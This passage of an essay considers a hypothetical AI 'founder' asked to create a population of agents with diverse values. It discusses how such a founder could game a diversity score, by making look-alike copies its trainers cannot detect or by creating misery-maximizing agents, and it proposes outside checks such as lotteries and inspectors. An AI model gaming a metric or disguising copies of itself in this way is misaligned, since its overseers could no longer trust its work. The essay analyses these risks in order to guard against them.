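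Together, these experiments are good evidence that optimizing a measure of diversity often produces differences its designers didn't want, especially ones that are easy to learn. They are much weaker evidence about a founder that values plurality itself, because none of these programs had such a preference and the experiments involved movements and texts, not value systems. A more capable founder would better understand what its trainers wanted. That would help it avoid making look-alikes if it shared their aim, but if it didn't, it could make look-alikes that were harder to detect.

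### Real differences from one maker

Even if the founder sincerely wants real differences and creates a thousand agents that disagree about important matters, it still has to choose their value systems, and it may leave out those it can't imagine or tolerate. An eighteenth-century slaveholder who tried to list every moral view worth representing might have included a dozen religions and several theories of government but omitted the view that his slaves should vote.

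Limited tolerance creates a different problem. Suppose the founder discards any value system whose future it would rate less than half as valuable as its own. If the founder's values are correct, this removes only mistaken systems. But if its values are badly wrong, it may well rate the correct systems below that threshold and discard them. The population then protects against the founder's small errors but not its large ones, which matter most.

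The quality threshold in *Forty Shades of Blue* works similarly, since another model's ratings determine which differences count. This is sensible for metaphors and shades of blue, but riskier for ethics, where the standards used to judge the answers may be mistaken.

A sincere pluralist also has a reason to be selective, because intolerant agents threaten the others. The founder might therefore fill its population with patient agents who are always willing to bargain. They could differ deeply in other respects, and their society might be a good place to live. But no one in it would think that some things are too important to compromise on, as many abolitionists did.

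### Taking the choice away from the maker

The founder could draw value systems from people it didn't make, and choose them by lottery so that its own tastes have no influence. Using models from several companies is a weaker substitute. In Kong and colleagues' experiments, mixing model families did not reliably broaden the conversations, and people discussing matched topics on Reddit ranged more widely than the models did. The experiments studied open-ended conversations rather than moral judgments, but the results fit the evidence that models from different developers express similar values.

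A lottery among living people would leave out past and future people, and it would select some people with cruel values. If the founder built an agent for each winner from its own notes, the founder could misunderstand the winners in ways that happened to suit it.

The holders of a value system can help correct such misunderstandings. An inspector could ask each of them whether they would let the founder, or one of its agents, vote on their behalf. Agent 2 could accept the founder without losing anything, but Agent 6 would object as soon as a promise was at stake. This test doesn't depend on the founder's idea of difference. It also accounts for stakes, because people care most about being represented well on what matters to them.

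It has weaknesses too. The founder could design copies that insist they are unique, so the answers are most informative when they come from holders the founder didn't design. Two sects that disagree about one line of a creed might also each refuse to be represented by the other. The inspector could discourage trivial refusals by charging a small fee for each, though a fee is a heavier burden on those who have less.

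Independent resources let those holders act on their disagreement. But if the founder still chooses who receives them, making the gifts permanent could increase its preference for look-alikes. A founder that can never take a gift back has more reason to give it to agents it trusts, and it will probably trust its own copies most. So somebody else should choose the recipients, for example by lottery.

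Agents that are free to revise their values might eventually think of something the founder couldn't imagine and nobody put on the original list. Even copies might come to disagree if they learned from different experiences. Kong and colleagues' results suggest that talking to one another may not be enough for this to happen. But the models they studied could not update their weights and received almost no new information from outside, so the results are weak evidence about agents that keep learning from the world.

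Freedom can also reduce variety. If agents can copy themselves, those whose values favor rapid copying may outnumber the rest, and rich agents may buy out or convert poor ones. But competition doesn't have to produce uniformity. In nature, a species that becomes very common can attract specialized parasites and predators, which leaves room for rarer species. It is unclear whether value systems would behave like this. A limit on copying, or a guaranteed minimum share for each value system, would protect the rare ones, as long as someone besides the founder could enforce it.

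### Cruelty as a source of diversity

A founder that avoided look-alikes might make the opposite error and create cruel or destructive value systems to raise its score. If the score increases with distance, the highest-scoring partner for a welfare maximizer is an agent that wants as much suffering as possible. Two opposed camps had the highest average distance in the four-answer example, and the same is true of larger groups. By that measure, 500 welfare maximizers and 500 misery maximizers would score slightly higher than a thousand unrelated value systems.

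The effective number removes this particular incentive because its similarity scores never go below 0. A misery maximizer therefore adds exactly as much as any other system that has nothing in common with the rest. But a founder that had run out of ideas for decent systems could still raise its score by creating misery maximizers.

Even someone who values variety for its own sake has reasons to object to cruel agents. An agent that tortures needs victims, and one that destroys others may reduce the number of value systems. If other agents always stop a cruel agent from acting on its wishes, it may lead a frustrated and miserable life.

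Language-model researchers handle the equivalent problem by rewarding diversity only in answers that are good enough. But if the founder sets the standard for value systems, it may again exclude whatever it can't tolerate. A narrower rule would restrict only conduct. Agents could hold any view about welfare, promises, honor or God, but none of them could torture, enslave or destroy others, and the founder could not create an agent whose aims required such acts. This rule would allow Agent 6, even though that agent would let ten people die to return a boat on time. The founder might still define "destroy" to suit itself, so people outside its control should help write and apply the rule.

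Refusing to create a cruel agent is also different from getting rid of one that already exists. The founder wrongs nobody by not creating a sadist, but a living person with cruel values still has a claim to fair treatment. A court can stop him from hurting people without trying to erase his outlook. Others who want to understand that outlook can read about it in a book, which doesn't require giving votes or resources to an agent who holds it.
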